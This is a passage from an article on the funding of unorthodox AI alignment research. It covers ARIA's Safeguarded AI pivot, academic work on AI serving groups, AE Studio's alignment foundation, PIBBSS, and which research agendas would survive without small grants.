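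ARIA now marks the project as closed and gives no amount for it. The award probably just reached the end of its term, since six other projects on the list, four of them at universities, have also closed. There seems to be no public figure for the UK AI Security Institute's contribution to the agenda either. The institute's *Learning Theory* mainly calls for research on how training shapes a network's behaviour in new situations, which is closer to Timaeus's work than to Kosoy's. The state did help to sustain her agenda, but outsiders can't tell how much of it the state paid for, and the £59 million doesn't indicate that share.

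The programme has since changed direction. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning, and had offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals. Shortly before the deadline, davidad told colleagues that he would probably select none of the teams, because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls that a colleague asked why they didn't stop at once, and that the chief executive agreed to stop.

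ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, from May 2026, moves the £18 million to mathematical tools and says that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA dropped a planned call for applications in areas such as energy and turned to cybersecurity, where it wants large numbers of AI agents to write software and prove it correct. Davidad became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped him run the programme, replaced him as director.

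These were sensible responses to what had happened in AI, and ARIA left the existing contracts for tools and theory unchanged. But ARIA later put out a call for teams that can build secure software in eight-week sprints, which offers little to a lone theorist. The programme has also become more orthodox, because it now relies on frontier models for much of the work. A large state budget protected the people who already had contracts but did not commit ARIA to the original agenda.

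### What professors can take on

Academics have done much better with the idea that an AI should serve a group of people who disagree. Ariel Procaccia at Harvard, for example, received $233,264 for a project on it in 2024 and 2025, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems.

The difficulty can arise with just three people and three policies, A, B and C, that an AI might follow. One person ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy the AI follows, a majority would rather it followed a different one.

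Scholars have known about such cycles since the eighteenth century, and the study of voting rules is an established part of economics and computer science. A professor can therefore publish on the problem in existing journals and supervise students who already know the methods. A professor's salary also continues when a grant ends. The premise is unusual in alignment, where most researchers imagine one AI and one user, but not in Procaccia's discipline. Bergemann and Morris have the same advantage.

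A theory that belongs to no discipline is harder to sustain at a university. A student needs results that examiners will recognise within the few years her funding lasts, and her supervisor needs papers to win the next grant. Both have reasons to choose a part of the agenda they can finish, which may leave undone the part that matters most for alignment. A mentor who had led a fellowship for such theorists complained in 2024 that no venue was devoted mainly to this sort of basic research.

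Professors also have trouble using short grants to hire people. At a webinar on the Alignment Project, one applicant pointed out that starting within two weeks of a decision left no time to recruit anyone. A tenured professor can keep thinking about an unusual problem for decades, but a four-month award mostly helps professors who already have a team.

Funders who want to support both academics and independent researchers may still end up funding mostly academics. The organisation now called FAR.AI, on whose board Adam Gleave sat, received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to make grants to both. *Grantmaking*, its description of the programme, says that FAR.AI could consider only people nominated by experts because it had little capacity to evaluate applications. All four grantees listed there were at universities, and their projects were on fairly mainstream subjects such as defending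 models against attacks.

### Neglected ideas at a company

AE Studio, the software company with an alignment team, looks for ideas that others have overlooked and builds quick tests of them. It has also founded a non-profit, the AI Alignment Foundation, whose current work includes:

- **Self-other overlap**, which trains a model to represent itself and other people in similar ways, in the hope that it will deceive them less.
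- **Gradient routing**, which confines what a network learns from certain data to a chosen part of the network, so that developers can find or remove it later.
- **Endogenous steering resistance**, the tendency of some models to return to their task after researchers interfere with their internal activity.
- **Self-interpretation adapters**, small additions to a model that help it describe its own internal states.

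These ideas are unusual, but all four concern networks that people can train now. The foundation chooses ideas more because they are neglected than because they depart from mainstream views, and a machine-learning engineer can test them in weeks. Its funders include the AI Security Institute and Anthropic, so it depends less on AE Studio's profits than the company's own programme does.

The foundation also offers grants and fiscal sponsorship to independent researchers outside the company and accepts applications at any time, according to *Funding*, a directory of AI safety funders last updated in March 2026. Fiscal sponsorship could solve the affiliation problem for someone applying to a body like the Alignment Project. The directory doesn't give the size or length of the grants, so it is hard to tell how many people could live on them.

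The foundation's fellowship has clearer terms. *AIAF Fellowship 2026* offered six people $12,000 each for eight weeks, a rate of $78,000 a year, with free computing and a manager who would work with them every day. Applicants need a strong background in machine learning, and AE Studio's alignment team sets the direction of the research. The fellowship could help an independent researcher find work, but she would have to put her own agenda aside.

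### PIBBSS and the case for funding odd ideas

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, comes closest to being an institution built for unorthodox research. Ammann co-founded it in 2021, before moving to ARIA. It runs a summer fellowship, mainly for researchers from other disciplines, and supports a few affiliates with a record of excellent work.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000 through Manifund in 2024. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024), he writes that existing institutions neglected this kind of basic research. He thought some of it was unlikely to pay off but could be critical if alignment turned out to be harder than he expected. He also wanted more people who could connect theory with experiments and start new lines of research. He thought they needed 12 to 24 months to develop, but MATS lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension. MATS also chose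 participants to suit its mentors rather than for their own ideas.

Kidd was impressed by what earlier participants had done. Adam Shai had studied language models using computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what information a system must store to predict its future. Martín Soto had worked on decision theory, and Gabriel Weil on making AI companies legally liable for the risks they create. Kidd admitted that he did not know how to evaluate such speculative research and was relying on PIBBSS to do it.

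His main reservation was that PIBBSS seemed to be moving towards mainstream interpretability. He thought the field needed "a home for 'weird ideas'" and urged PIBBSS to remain one. He also wanted it to publish more about how it chose people, and doubted that his money made much difference to an organisation with a large budget.

Ammann replied that she had not been entirely happy with the results of the first two years. She had seen many theories that felt compelling but led to nothing concrete, because nobody had found a way to test them. She wanted roughly 10 to 15 per cent of fellows to do experiments on machine learning, and would worry about the programme's character if the share rose above 20 per cent. Lucas Teixeira, then research director of PIBBSS, preferred theory that could quickly be applied to current networks, but did not want his taste to limit everyone. He thought that after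 MIRI ended its agent-foundations work, PIBBSS had more reason to host research he would not have chosen himself.

Adam Scholl asked whether such a programme would have admitted Darwin, Carnot or Shannon, whose work had not depended on immediate feedback from existing systems. Teixeira thought it would, and doubted that Carnot and Shannon had worked without drawing on the engineering of their day. He may be right, but a theorist of superintelligence has no existing system to study as Carnot had the steam engine. If PIBBSS expects quick tests, it will tend to favour theories that apply to language models.

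Another commenter doubted that agent foundations would help even if it succeeded, arguing that companies would use easier methods if AI improved slowly and probably wouldn't stop to use harder ones if it improved very fast. Kidd answered that the theory could help people check alignment research done by AI during a moratorium. The commenter thought this was the best argument for agent foundations but still wasn't sure it justified starting the work now.

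### What would survive without small grants

Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI safety would continue almost unchanged, because Astera pays him. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda could probably continue as long as Coefficient Giving supported it, and her theorems would also help her apply for academic money. But she has one fewer large funder now that the ARIA project has closed.

Work on natural abstractions would be harder to sustain. Fernando Rosas still has an ARIA project at the University of Sussex on how to model the world at several scales, so research on related questions would continue, but that project would not pay Wentworth and Lorell to develop natural latents. They might get a large grant through a host charity, but they would have to present a long search for the right concepts as a project with milestones.

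The tiling agents agenda looks the most exposed. Demski has already lost one institution's support, and none of the bodies described here has an obvious place for his work, except perhaps PIBBSS. At least these two of the nine agendas that reject the language-model assumption would therefore probably lose most of their paid work.

A hopeful reading is that such losses reflect a lack of places more than a deep conflict between institutions and unusual ideas. Scientist AI, the economics of AI incentives and Procaccia's work on groups are all based at institutions, and ARIA paid two independent researchers to do very abstract mathematics. But Bengio was already one of the world's best-known computer scientists, and the economists used methods their disciplines had long accepted. They did not need support from anyone in alignment while they worked out whether their ideas made sense.

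The less hopeful reading is that institutions mostly adopt agendas after individuals have made them presentable. This reading better fits the ideas that began within alignment. Kosoy had worked on the subject for about eight years, partly with charitable money, before ARIA funded her. Davidad developed his vision before he had a state budget for it, and Timaeus grew after others had spent years on the mathematics. Even Ammann, describing how PIBBSS had helped Shai, noted that Shai's ideas were already relatively mature when he arrived.

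She proposed that PIBBSS take ideas at their earliest stages and develop them until other funders could judge them. If it did this well, it could replace part of what small grants do, although a summer is much shorter than the one or two years Kidd thought people needed. Some researchers would also manage without a grant at first, as Byrnes did while he had another job.
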